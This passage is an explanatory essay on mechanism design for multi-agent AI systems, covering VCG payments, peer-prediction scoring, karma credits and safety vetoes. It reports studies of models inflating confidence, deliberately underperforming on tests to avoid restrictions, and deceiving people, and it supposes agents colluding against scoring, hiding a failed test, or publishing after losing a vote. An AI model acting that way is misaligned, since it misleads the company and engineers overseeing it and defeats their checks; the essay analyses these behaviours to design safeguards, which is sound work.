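A designer's choice between the two models also determines who prevails if time runs out before a dispute is resolved. Automation that follows the negotiation model eventually gives in, so the human has the advantage at a fixed deadline. Under the war of attrition model, the automation may never concede, which gives the machine the advantage. Rothfuß accepts that authority is then no longer equal.

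Rothfuß tested the approach in two settings. The first was a simulated search-and-rescue task with a remotely operated robot, where the operator and the automation could disagree about which of them should drive. An existing system let either one start a change of control, which could lead to repeated switching. Rothfuß added negotiation to this system. The second setting was a driving simulator with a grid of streets, where he compared his designs with ones in which either the driver or the car always led, and measured the extra travel time. He reports that the new designs significantly improved joint performance and that participants tended to prefer them.

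These results support negotiation under his assumptions, including that neither side is consistently the better decision-maker. If the security agent is right about a flaw 95 per cent of the time and the engineer 65 per cent, bargaining over whether the flaw exists would give her weaker judgement more influence. The models also leave out learning over repeated disputes. An engineer who noticed that the coding agent always gave way after nine minutes could hold out for ten every time, even when she cared little about the date. The agent would then be unable to tell from her silence how much the decision mattered.

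## Using payments to learn how much a decision matters to each agent

The engineer lost little by holding out, so the coding agent could not tell from her silence how much the publication date mattered to her. A company can make insisting expensive by charging any agent that changes the decision. An agent that cares little about the outcome then does better to leave the choice to the others.

### When cooperating agents exaggerate

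Agents that share one payoff don't need such charges. If the company rewarded all three agents only for the quality of the whole release, each would do best by telling the others exactly what it knew, and the company would only need to make sure they could communicate. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) likewise see no problem in private information when the agents' incentives are fully aligned.

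Other agents can gain by exaggerating. Some serve different people, as when a supplier's agent and a customer's agent settle a delivery date. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) distinguish research on such agents from research on systems that try to maximise one overall measure. Others work for the same company, which trained or selected each one on its own part of the task. If the company tries ten versions of a security agent and keeps the one that stops the most flawed releases, it may well keep a version that calls every flaw critical, although nobody wanted that.

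*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested language models for this tendency. The experimenters fixed each model's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the model to report its confidence under different payoffs. The models inflated their reports when the system selected the most confident agents. Scoring the reports for accuracy reduced the inflation but did not remove it.

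Scoring agents on the accuracy of their stated confidence may not be enough to stop them exaggerating. A common rule, the Brier score, deducts the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. An agent that is 60 per cent sure but claims to be 80 per cent sure loses an extra 0.2², or 0.04, on average. If selection is worth 0.1 to the agent and only the higher claim secures it, the agent still gains an average of 0.06 by exaggerating.

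### The Clarke payment

Mechanism design is the study of rules that produce a desired outcome when agents hold private information and may misreport it. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022) illustrates it with two children sharing a cake. A parent can't know which pieces the children would consider equal, but doesn't need to if one child cuts and the other chooses, because the child who cuts has a reason to cut evenly.

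For the release, suppose the coding agent values publishing at 8, while the security and documentation agents value holding at 5 and 2. Publishing should win by 8 to 7. But if agents pay nothing for their reports, the security agent can claim 100. If the agents on the winning side pay what they reported, a truthful coding agent pays 8 for something worth 8 to it. It would rather report 7.1, but it doesn't know the others' numbers. If it guesses too low, the company holds back a release it should have published.

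The economist Edward Clarke published a solution in 1971. The company chooses the option with the highest reported total and charges each agent the loss that its presence causes the others:

Payment = best total the others could have had without the agent − the others' total under the chosen option

| Agent | Value of publishing | Value of holding | Others' best total without it | Others' total if the company publishes | Payment |
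|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 0 | 7 (hold) | 0 | 7 |
| Security | 0 | 5 | 8 (publish) | 8 | 0 |
| Documentation | 0 | 2 | 8 (publish) | 8 | 0 |

The coding agent pays 7 and comes out ahead by 1. The other two pay nothing, because the company would have published without either of them.

If the security agent reports 10 instead of 5, holding wins by 12 to 8. Without the security agent, publishing would have won, and the other two agents would have had a total of 8 instead of 2. The security agent therefore pays 6 for a result worth only 5 to it.

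When agents compete for one thing, such as an hour in the test environment, the winner's Clarke payment is the second-highest bid. William Vickrey analysed auctions with that rule in 1961, and Theodore Groves generalised the payments in 1973, so economists call the family Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms.

### Why the truth is the best report

Subtracting the payment from the agent's true value gives:

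Net gain = agent's true value of the chosen option + others' reported total for that option − best total the others could have had without the agent

The last term contains only the other agents' reports, so the agent cannot change it. The best option for the agent is therefore the one with the highest sum of the first two terms, its true value and the others' reported total. The company chooses the option with the highest sum of the agent's reported value and the others' reported total. If the agent reports its true value, the two sums are identical, so the company picks the option that is best for the agent. A false report cannot lead to an option that is better for the agent.

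The proof holds even if the other agents are dishonest and the agent cannot predict what they will report. A rule under which no agent gains by misreporting what it knows or wants is called a truthful mechanism.

Payments make this possible. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says that if there are at least three possible outcomes and agents may have any preferences among them, the only truthful rule without payments lets one agent dictate the result. (A limited budget spread over many decisions can partly replace money.)

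The rule maximises the total value to the agents, which may differ from the company's interest. If the company has given the coding agent too strong a preference for publishing, the decision will be biased towards publishing even if the agent reports honestly. The rule also considers customers' interests only if at least one agent values them.

### Automated agents and blocks

Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991), in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, proposed the payment as a way for software agents to reach agreement with less negotiation. In their example, three agents want different arrangements of some blocks and vote on six possible arrangements.

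Each agent must first assign a value to every arrangement, and Ephrati and Rosenschein compare three ways to do so. If an arrangement has value only when it satisfies an agent's whole goal, the agent with the most valuable goal gets that goal and pays 3. If partly satisfying a goal has some value, the same agent gets its goal but pays 1.5. In the third method, each agent takes the value of its goal and subtracts the cost of the moves still needed to reach it. The chosen arrangement is then a compromise one move away from every goal, and nobody pays. The agents' goals are the same in all three cases, so even with a payment rule, someone must still decide how agents should calculate their values.

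The rule also discourages false reports only in the vote. If a program instead computes the best compromise from the agents' declared goals, an agent can gain by declaring a false goal. And if an agent's share of the resulting work grows with the value it reported, it has a reason to report a lower value, so the company has to fix the shares beforehand.

### Refunds, collusion and withheld facts

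Giving the coding agent's payment of 7 to the two agents that lost the vote would encourage them to exaggerate, even though it would seem fair. Suppose the company splits the payment equally, so that each gets 3.5. If the security agent reported 5.9 instead of 5, publishing would still win, by 8 to 7.9, but the coding agent would pay 7.9 and the security agent would get 3.95. If the documentation agent also exaggerated, reporting 2.9 instead of 2, holding would win by 8.8 to 8, and the company would make the wrong choice.

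Ephrati and Rosenschein therefore direct the money to agents outside the group that voted. They also suggest recording it as a debt, which an agent repays by working towards others' goals later, so the agents need no common currency. But they do not resolve how to stop an agent from joining one group after another without ever repaying. A company that owns all the agents can more simply deduct credits from an account and give them to nobody.

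Collusion is harder to prevent. If the security and documentation agents both report 10 for holding, holding wins by 20 to 8, even though publishing was worth more in total. Neither agent pays anything, because holding would still have won by 10 to 8 if either one had not voted. Ephrati and Rosenschein acknowledge that coalitions can manipulate the rule in this way. The danger may be greater with software, because an agent that could enter a copy of itself in the vote would not need a partner.

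The proof also assumes that each agent knows its own values and that no other agent's information would change them. Suppose the coding agent knows about a failed test that would raise the security agent's value for holding from 5 to 7. Holding would then win 9 to 8, so the coding agent does better by not mentioning the test. The payment gives it a reason to report honestly how much it values publishing, but not to disclose the test.

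Payments also have practical drawbacks. *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* points out that agents have to reveal all their preferences to a central vote counter. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026), which applies VCG payments to planning agents, notes that calculating each agent's payment requires solving the planning problem again without that agent. With ten agents, the company would solve it up to 11 times.

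### Trade between two agents

Sometimes the payments add up to a deficit. Suppose the coding agent has booked the test environment for an hour and would lose 4 by giving it up, while the security agent would gain 7 from having it. They should trade. Under the VCG rule, the security agent pays 4, the loss it causes, and the coding agent receives 7, the gain it makes possible. The company has to add the other 3.

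A cleverer rule cannot avoid this problem in general. As Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, summarises it, a 1983 theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite shows that no rule for trade between two parties with private information can have all three of these properties:

- The trade happens whenever the buyer values the thing more than the seller.
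- The buyer's payment covers what the seller receives.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.

The theorem applies when the two values are independent and their ranges overlap, so that nobody can be sure beforehand whether a trade is worthwhile. If each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the VCG subsidy averages 1.67, equal to the average gain from trading. A fixed price of 5 needs no subsidy and gives neither agent a reason to lie. However, it captures only three-quarters of the possible gain on average, because it misses some worthwhile trades, such as one between a seller whose value is 6 and a buyer whose value is 8.

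Ghoroghi concludes that designers should ask which property to give up and what the consequences would be. A company that owns both agents can order them to take part or can create the missing credits. If the agents belong to different companies, either one may refuse to trade, and someone has to fund the subsidy with real money.

### What a payment means to software

A charge of 6 credits is only a number in a file unless it changes what the agent does. Suppose an agent acts as if it were maximising:

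Value of the outcome − w × payment

The weight w measures how strongly an agent's choices respond to payments, and the proof above applies when w is 1. For any other positive weight, the agent's best report is its true value divided by w.

If w is 0.5, the security agent should report 10 instead of 5. It pays 6, but this counts as only 3 in its choices, so it gains 2 overall. If w is 2, the coding agent should report 4 instead of 8. Holding then wins, although publishing is worth more. If w is 0, the security agent can report any number, as if the company charged nothing.

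A company could try several ways to make an agent's choices respond:

- It can let the agent spend credits on later decisions. This won't work for an agent that starts every task afresh, because it has no later decisions to save for.
- It can subtract payments from the score that it uses to train the agent. This affects how later versions behave.
- It can use permissions. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, separates what an agent is able to do from what the designer allows, and treats the prospect of future permissions as an incentive to behave well now.

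All of these depend on what the agent pursues. Ghoroghi makes the same point about penalties, which work only to the extent that agents value what the institution controls. A company can have software block forbidden commands instead of relying on penalties, but blocking does not reveal how much a decision matters to an agent.

A payment rule doesn't require software to want things the way a person does. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, offer several readings of "AI preferences". Two of these are whatever training has reinforced, and a shorthand for choices consistent enough that an observer can describe them as maximising something. The second reading is enough for a payment rule, provided that the payments are part of what the agent's choices appear to maximise.

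Language-model agents may lack that consistency. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that VCG mechanisms fail for these agents because their preferences change with their prompts. It argues that, for any payment scheme, some set of prompts gives at least one agent a reason to misreport. The standard proof still holds if an agent's values stay the same from its report to the outcome, so the claim seems to depend on those values changing, or on uncertainty about which values are the true ones. Bergemann and colleagues treat their results as conditional on the prompt. On either view, a company that rewords an agent's instructions should test again whether the agent reports honestly.

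### How language models respond

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested language models in a sealed-bid VCG auction and found that whether they bid truthfully depended on the model. Truthful bidding is provably optimal for a rational agent in this kind of auction, but that doesn't guarantee that a given model will bid truthfully.

People do not always follow the incentive either. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which people misreported their preferences even though honesty was their best strategy. One reason may be that the advantage of honesty is hard to see. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, whenever a bid above the bidder's true value would win at a profit, an honest bid would win at the same price. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) explains that bidders have to compare the two bids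 case by case to see this, holding the rival bids fixed each time. Overbidding can look attractive to a bidder who instead compares a profitable win from a high bid with a loss from an honest bid against different rival bids.

An auction with a rising price makes this easier. If the security agent values an hour in the test environment at 9, it only has to stay in while the price is below 9 and leave when the price reaches 9. It could never do better by leaving earlier or staying longer. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tests language models in both formats and argues that a simple interface steers their behaviour.

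A calculator may also help agents use payment-based rules. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* describes a further experiment on 200 queries in which agents could calculate the payoff of each possible report before choosing one. The agents could then use two payment-based rules, though neither was better on every measure. In a separate replay with the agents' beliefs held fixed, an accuracy score led to the same selection as those beliefs on only 2.5 per cent of queries, compared with 100 per cent under the paper's own payment rule. The replay is better evidence of what the rules reward than of what a model would choose by itself.

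### Hidden information and hidden actions

A payment for reports also doesn't constrain the agent's later actions. If the coding agent loses the vote, it may still publish unless something prevents it. Rauba and colleagues argue that economists' existing theory of principal-agent problems suits such cases. In these problems, a principal delegates work to an agent that knows things the principal doesn't and may have different goals. The principal can be a person or a supervising AI agent.

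Economists divide the difficulty into adverse selection, which arises from what the agent hides before it gets the job, such as a goal of its own, and moral hazard, which arises from what it does unobserved afterwards, such as skipping the tests. Rauba and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a gold mine. A find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one-third to two-thirds. The owner can't see how hard the miner works, so a fixed wage gives the miner no reason to work hard. A $100 bonus for the larger find is enough to motivate him, and it raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

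They find the same conditions in teams of language models. A supervising agent doesn't see everything its helpers have read, can't interpret their internal calculations, and often receives only a selective account of their reasoning. As evidence of conflicting goals, they cite experiments in which models deceived people or pursued aims nobody had given them.

The comparison is useful, but a company can do things with software that an employer can't do with employees. It can log every command, or run the same agent twice on the same facts with different payoffs. If the agent's reports don't change, it is probably not responding to those payoffs. Any remaining errors are then more likely due to missing information or poor judgement, which a bonus would not correct.

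### Abilities an agent can hide but not fake

An agent can claim any value in a vote, but it can't overstate its ability on a test it is incapable of passing. It can only understate its ability, by failing deliberately. Bergemann and colleagues build their theory on this asymmetry. Deliberate failure, known as sandbagging, matters when a company uses test scores to decide what an agent may do.

In their model, the agent knows the right action but prefers one that is higher by a fixed amount, called its bias. The company doesn't know the right action and can only set an upper limit. Suppose the action is spending, and the right amount is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €1,000. With a bias of €300, the best limit is €700, because the agent reaches it whenever the right amount is above €400, and the right amount then averages €700. In general, the best limit is €1,000 minus the bias,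 or the most the agent is able to spend if that is lower.

The table uses two of the paper's curves for how bias might vary with ability:

| | Most it is able to spend | Bias | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bias rises with ability** | | | |
| Weaker agent | €800 | €220 | €780 |
| Stronger agent | €1,000 | €300 | €700 |
| **Bias falls with ability** | | | |
| Weaker agent | €800 | €180 | €800 |
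| Stronger agent | €1,000 | €100 | €900 |

In the first case, the stronger agent can fail the test on purpose and get the looser limit of €780. The company's best option is then to give both agents the same limit, about €737 if the two are equally likely, so the test is useless. In the second case, the stronger agent has no reason to fail and the weaker one cannot pass, so the company does as well as if it knew everything about both agents.

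This asymmetry makes the designer's task easier for ability than for values. The company doesn't have to deter agents from overstating their ability, and it can deter them from understating it by never giving looser permissions for a lower score. But that rule conflicts with the common safety practice of restricting a model more tightly once it shows a dangerous ability. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models deliberately underperformed when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Their own model is preliminary and very simple, and a real agent's ability and bias will not lie on a single curve. Even so, a company that tightens limits as scores rise should check whether its agents are deliberately underperforming.

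### Scoring agents against each other

Bergemann and colleagues also point out that rewards for AI agents need not cost money, so a designer can make them as large as necessary. A company can then reward honesty by comparing the agents' reports, even when it can't check the facts.

Suppose two agents inspect a release that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, neither finds a flaw. If it is unsafe, exactly one of them does. An agent that finds nothing should therefore think there is a two-thirds chance that the other found nothing too, and an agent that finds a flaw can be certain that the other found nothing. The company treats each report as a prediction of the other agent's report and scores it:

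Score = 2 × probability given to what the other agent reported − sum of the squared probabilities

If the other agent is honest, the average scores are:

| | Reports nothing | Reports a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Found nothing | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Found a flaw | 0.78 | 1.00 |

An honest agent earns 0.22 points more in either row. If each agent also gains 1 point when the company publishes, the company can multiply the scores by 10, so that an agent that hides a flaw loses 2.2 points to gain 1.

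Bergemann and colleagues describe an experiment with language models that supports the general idea. Qiu and two colleagues scored models' answers by how well they helped predict other models' answers, then used the scores to retrain a model that had learned to deceive. The retraining recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost.

The method requires the company to know what each agent should believe about the other, and collusion can defeat it. If both inspectors always report that they found nothing, each scores 0.78 every time, compared with an average of 0.67 for honest reports, and the company publishes every unsafe release. Two inspectors that can coordinate would both gain this way, although neither could gain by lying while the other was honest. Bergemann and colleagues leave deterring such collusion to future work.

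## Using a limited budget of priority across many decisions

When the same agents compete every day, they can give up future priority instead of money in exchange for going first. An agent that goes first today has a weaker claim tomorrow, so it does better to save its claims for the decisions that matter most to it.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-day example. A motorway's fast lanes have room for half the drivers, and each driver has one token, which admits her on one of the two days. On each day she is equally likely to be in a hurry or not. Suppose the fast lanes are worth 5 to her when she is in a hurry and 1 when she isn't.

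If she isn't in a hurry today, using the token gains her at most 1. If she saves it, then in the worst case everyone else has saved theirs too, and a lottery admits half of them tomorrow. Tomorrow's trip is worth 3 on average, so even then the token is worth 1.5 and she should keep it. Nobody has to check whether she is really in a hurry. The argument works whenever an urgent trip is worth more than three times as much as an ordinary one.

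### The karma mechanism

A token that always buys one entry can't show whether a driver is slightly late or about to miss a flight. Karma mechanisms use bids instead:

1. Every agent starts with the same number of credits, called karma, which it can't sell or give away.
2. When agents compete, each makes a sealed bid no higher than its balance.
3. The highest bidder gets priority and pays its bid. The others pay nothing, and a coin toss settles a tie.
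4. The system divides the payments among all the agents, including the winners.

New balance = old balance − bid (if the agent won) + share of all the payments

The total number of credits stays the same, so the scheme can run indefinitely. Designers can vary the payments. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) also considers a version in which the winner pays the loser directly. In the 2025 paper, all the winners pay the lowest winning bid.

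*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the basic version with three cars that meet in pairs at junctions. Many other pairs meet at the same time, and the payments come to 3 credits for each car in an encounter.

| Encounter | Urgent car | Other car | Purple's balance | Blue's balance | Orange's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 9 | 9 | 9 |
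| 1 | Purple bids 6 | Blue bids 2 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | Blue bids 6 | Orange bids 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | Orange bids 6 | Purple bids 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In the first encounter, purple spends 6 and gets 3 back, while blue gives way and receives 3. After three encounters, each car has gone first once when it was urgent and given way once when it wasn't, and all the balances are back at 9. If going first is worth 5 to an urgent car and 1 to any other, the total benefit is 15, compared with an average of 9 if coin tosses had decided who went first.

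### What the theory predicts

An agent's best bid depends on what the others bid, now and later. The usual prediction is a stationary Nash equilibrium, in which each agent bids by a rule based on its own urgency and balance, and no agent could do better by changing its rule while the others keep theirs. The distribution of balances across the population also stays the same from round to round, so the best rule does not change over time.

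The 2022 paper proves that such an equilibrium exists in a very large population if the total amount of karma stays constant. It leaves open whether there is only one, and whether agents that learn from experience will reach it. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) computed equilibria for self-driving cars at junctions. The total loss from delays was close to what a central controller could achieve, unless the cars gave too little weight to the future.

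The 2025 result concerns both fairness and efficiency, which it measures with Nash welfare, the product of the users' average gains over having no access. Users with greater rights of access can be given more weight. Gains of 4 and 4 give a product of 16, while gains of 7 and 1 give only 7, although both add up to 8. The best allocation also doesn't depend on the scale on which each user states her gains. If one user multiplies all her numbers by ten, every product grows by the same factor, so the same allocation is still the best.

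Elokda and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the allocation with the highest Nash welfare is an equilibrium of the karma mechanism. There must be so many users that no single bid changes the price, and users must look far ahead. Each user's urgency must vary at random, independently of other users' urgency and her own past urgency, and the mechanism must not affect it. Demand for each resource must exceed supply.

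The last condition, called Nash balance, is harder to check. It holds, for example, when the resource is so scarce that no user can have it every time her need is greatest. When it fails, the best allocation may give some users more than an equal share of the resource. Karma can't reproduce that allocation, because with a single resource and equal rights it gives everyone an equal share in the long run. The proof also shows only that the best allocation is a possible equilibrium, and people may not reach it.

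### An experiment with 400 people

Elokda and colleagues tested karma on 400 people, in 20 groups of 20, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. After five practice rounds, each group played 50 rounds in which a program paired the players at random. Everyone started with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. In each round, players saw their own urgency and balance and had ten seconds to bid. The winner's urgency was added to her score, and a higher final score earned more money.

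The game had four versions, which combined two urgency distributions with two bidding rules. Urgency was either 5 in half the rounds and 1 in the rest, or 9 in a quarter of the rounds and 1 in the rest, so it averaged 3 in both cases. Players could either bid any amount up to their balance or bid only zero or half their balance. The table shows the gain over the expected score from coin tosses.

| Urgent rounds | Permitted bids | Average gain of the five groups | Range |
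|---|---|---|---|
| Half, worth 5 | Zero or half the balance | 5.1% | 2.1 to 9.7% |
| Half, worth 5 | Any amount | 5.4% | 0.8 to 9.1% |
| A quarter, worth 9 | Zero or half the balance | 10.7% | 3.3 to 17.3% |
| A quarter, worth 9 | Any amount | 8.3% | −0.9 to 13.5% |

Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than chance, but they achieved only about a fifth or less of the possible gain. When urgency is 5 half the time, at least one player in a pair is urgent in three rounds out of four. Always serving the more urgent player would average 4 points a round instead of 3, a gain of 33 per cent. In the other setting the possible gain is 50 per cent. The computed equilibria capture more than 99 per cent of the possible efficiency, so the shortfall came from how people bid. Many bid too much when they weren't urgent. Players whose bids were, on average, within about one credit of the equilibrium gained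 nearly as much as the theory predicts.

To see who gained, the researchers ranked the players and compared each tenth with the same tenth under simulated coin tosses. The bottom tenth, largely people who had stopped playing and for whom the program bid zero, did worse with karma, and the other nine did better. The paper's conclusion that almost everyone benefited rests on this comparison of tenths. It does not mean that almost everyone beat the average score under coin tosses. A typical player in the third-lowest tenth scored 2 per cent below that average, so roughly a quarter of the players fell short of it, compared with about half under real coin tosses. Most of the benefit went to the upper half, whose gains averaged between 24 and 32 per cent, depending on the version.

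Practice or training might help. In another test, 28 graduate students from a game theory class had a median gain of 37 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the online players in the same version. The two groups differed in more than their knowledge of game theory, so the comparison can't show what training would do for the online players.

### Food banks

American food banks have used a similar scheme for years. In Feeding America's "choice system", described by Canice Prendergast in 2022, food banks bid for donated food with credits called shares. At the end of each day, the system redistributes all the spent shares among the food banks, giving more to those that serve more people. Elokda and colleagues report that food banks spend only a small part of their shares each day and save the rest for times when other donations are scarce. Participation and donations both increased.

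This is better evidence that organisations will save and spend such credits sensibly than a 40-minute game is. But food banks also choose between many kinds of food, so some of the improvement may come from matching food to need, which doesn't require saving credits. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (2026) proposes credits for air traffic slots, which participants already hold and want to exchange.

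### Three other budgets

Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes in 2005. Each voter gets a stock of votes for a fixed series of decisions and may save some for later. Suppose the coding and documentation agents want to publish each of the next three releases, and the security agent wants to hold them all back but cares mainly about the third. If each agent casts one vote per release, the security agent loses all three decisions 2 to 1. If it saves its first two votes and the others don't save theirs, it wins the third decision 3 to 2.

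Jackson and Sonnenschein's linking of decisions (2007) limits how often an agent may make each report. An agent that is expected to be urgent in half of 40 decisions may report "urgent" exactly 20 times. They proved that over a long enough series, an agent gains almost nothing by misreporting more than the quota forces it to, if the others are equally truthful. The designer must know in advance how often each agent will be urgent. Elokda and colleagues simulated a designer who wrongly allowed about half or twice as many "urgent" reports as the players needed. The players still achieved about half of the possible gain. This was more than the online players achieved with karma, but the simulated players made no mistakes.

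In quadratic voting, an agent spends n² credits to cast n votes on a decision. Suppose an agent has 100 credits for two decisions and cares about them in the ratio 4 to 3. If each vote is equally likely to change the result, the agent should cast 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, since 64 + 36 = 100. Each additional vote on a decision takes more credits than the one before, so the agent does better by splitting its credits than by spending them all on the first decision. If every vote took one credit, the agent would spend all 100 on the first, and nobody could tell from its votes how much it cared about the second.

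| Scheme | What the budget limits | What the agent's choices reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Storable votes | Total votes over a fixed series of decisions | Which decisions are worth saving for |
| Linked decisions | How often the agent can make each report | Whether this decision is one of its urgent ones |
| Quadratic voting | The sum of the squared votes | How much it cares about one decision relative to another |
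| Karma | How much it can bid before it has to give way again | How urgent this decision is compared with those it expects later |

Karma suits agents that will compete indefinitely, because spent credits return to them, while storable votes suit a short list of decisions that everyone knows in advance.

### When the account is empty

Suppose the purple car is urgent in three encounters in a row. It bids 6 in each of the first two, and its balance falls from 9 to 6 and then to 3. In the third it can bid only 3, the same amount the orange car bid when it wasn't urgent, so a coin toss decides. If a car is urgent half the time, the chance of three urgent encounters in a row is one in eight, so a car can run short through bad luck even if it bids sensibly.

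The problem is worse with a fixed budget because no credits come in afterwards. Under karma, the computed efficiency loss from such cases is below 1 per cent, but this is an average, and a single outcome can still be very bad. An ambulance may need priority before its balance recovers, which is more serious than a commuter sometimes being late.

One remedy is to give some agents a larger share of the returned credits. An ambulance would then get priority more often, but still not be guaranteed it on any particular trip. Another remedy is to keep part of the resource out of the bidding. *Credit Fairness* (2026) discusses a different scheme, also called Karma, that can guarantee each agent a fixed fraction of its share of a resource pool on demand and use credits to allocate the rest. The scheme has theoretical guarantees only when that fraction is zero. A company could similarly reserve half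 an hour a day in the test environment for each agent, though some of that time would go to agents with nothing urgent to test.

### Copies of an agent

Dividing credits equally among agents rewards operators who run more agents. Suppose ten operators have one agent each, and the winners pay a total of 60 credits a day. Each operator gets 6 back. If one operator adds nine copies of her agent, the system divides the 60 credits among 19 agents. She then gets about 32 a day, and the others get about 3 each.

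The ban on transferring credits doesn't stop an operator from gaining credits by copying her agent, because the copy can bid from its own account to run the original agent's test. The company should therefore give each operator one account, however many agents she runs. Likewise, under the food banks' rule, a food bank that split itself in two would presumably gain nothing, because its shares depend on how many people it serves.

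Under quadratic voting, an operator can gain votes by splitting her credits among several accounts, even if the extra accounts bring no new credits. With 100 credits in one account, she can cast 10 votes on a decision. If she splits them equally among four accounts, each can cast 5 votes with its 25 credits, for a total of 20. To prevent this, the organiser has to know who controls each account, which is much harder when the agents come from different companies.

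### Urgency without a common scale

A high bid shows that a decision matters more to an agent than its other decisions do. It doesn't show that the decision matters more than another agent's. Suppose the company loses these amounts when an agent has to wait for the test environment:

| | Ordinary day | Urgent day |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation agent | 1 | 5 |
| Security agent | 10 | 50 |

If each agent cares only about its own losses, the two should bid the same way, because one row of losses is ten times the other. When the documentation agent has an urgent day and the security agent an ordinary one, the documentation agent wins, and the company loses 10 to avoid losing 5.

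Priority budgets don't compare one person's urgency with another's, which is an advantage in the public services that Elokda and colleagues have in mind. Nobody can prove that their own hurry matters more than a stranger's, and a rule that relied on such comparisons would reward exaggeration. In one of the calculations by Elokda and colleagues, drivers with a moderate but constant need would never get into the fast lanes if the most urgent drivers always went first.

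When all the agents work for one company, it can compare its own losses from delaying each request. If it has good records of those losses, it can use them to rank the requests directly. It could instead give the security agent more credits, but that agent would then also win some contests that matter little. Clarke payments compare values across agents, but only as the agents report them. Karma is most useful when the company has no good records of its losses, or when the agents serve people with equal claims.

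### Safety vetoes

Suppose one release in ten has a dangerous flaw, and the company gives the security agent five vetoes for the next 50 releases. The agent should need five on average, but there is a 38 per cent chance that more than five releases are flawed. With eight vetoes, the chance of having too few is still 6 per cent. Both figures assume that flaws occur independently. But a single faulty library can affect many releases at once, so the agent is most likely to run out of vetoes when the danger is greatest.

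The budget would also distort decisions made before it ran out. Early on, the agent might let a doubtful release through to save a veto for a worse one. Before the last release, it could use a leftover veto on a trivial fault without giving anything up. Whether to block a release should depend on how dangerous that release is, not on the number of earlier flaws.

The company should therefore apply safety vetoes first, as a fixed safety ranking does, and let the agents bid only on the options that remain. The security agent would still need credits to run a routine scan before the coding agent's test, but it could veto a dangerous release without any, and no other agent could use saved credits to override that veto.

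An agent with unlimited vetoes may overuse them, so the company needs another way to control their use. It can require the agent to identify a specific flaw that another program can reproduce, and have the engineer review a sample of vetoes each month. If many are baseless, she can tighten the conditions for using them. This ties the agent's limit to how well it has used its vetoes, and it never runs out of them during an emergency.

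### Karma and AI agents

None of this evidence comes from language-model agents. The players in the experiment were people, and Censi and colleagues calculated how self-driving cars should bid but did not observe any cars bidding. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes AI agents that give up some of their preferences at another agent's request in exchange for a virtual currency, but it presents this as a possible future.

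The results for people may not apply to AI agents. As with other credits, an agent that starts each task afresh has no reason to save karma unless its training or instructions make later tasks count. Models also differed in whether they bid truthfully in sealed-bid auctions, where the best bid is easier to work out than in a karma system.

A company could leave the bidding to ordinary software and have each agent only mark its requests as urgent or ordinary. Elokda and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for people, in which a person might decide only whether to compete while a program chooses the bid. The experiment found no significant difference overall between players limited to two bids and those who could bid any amount, so the simpler choice may work nearly as well.
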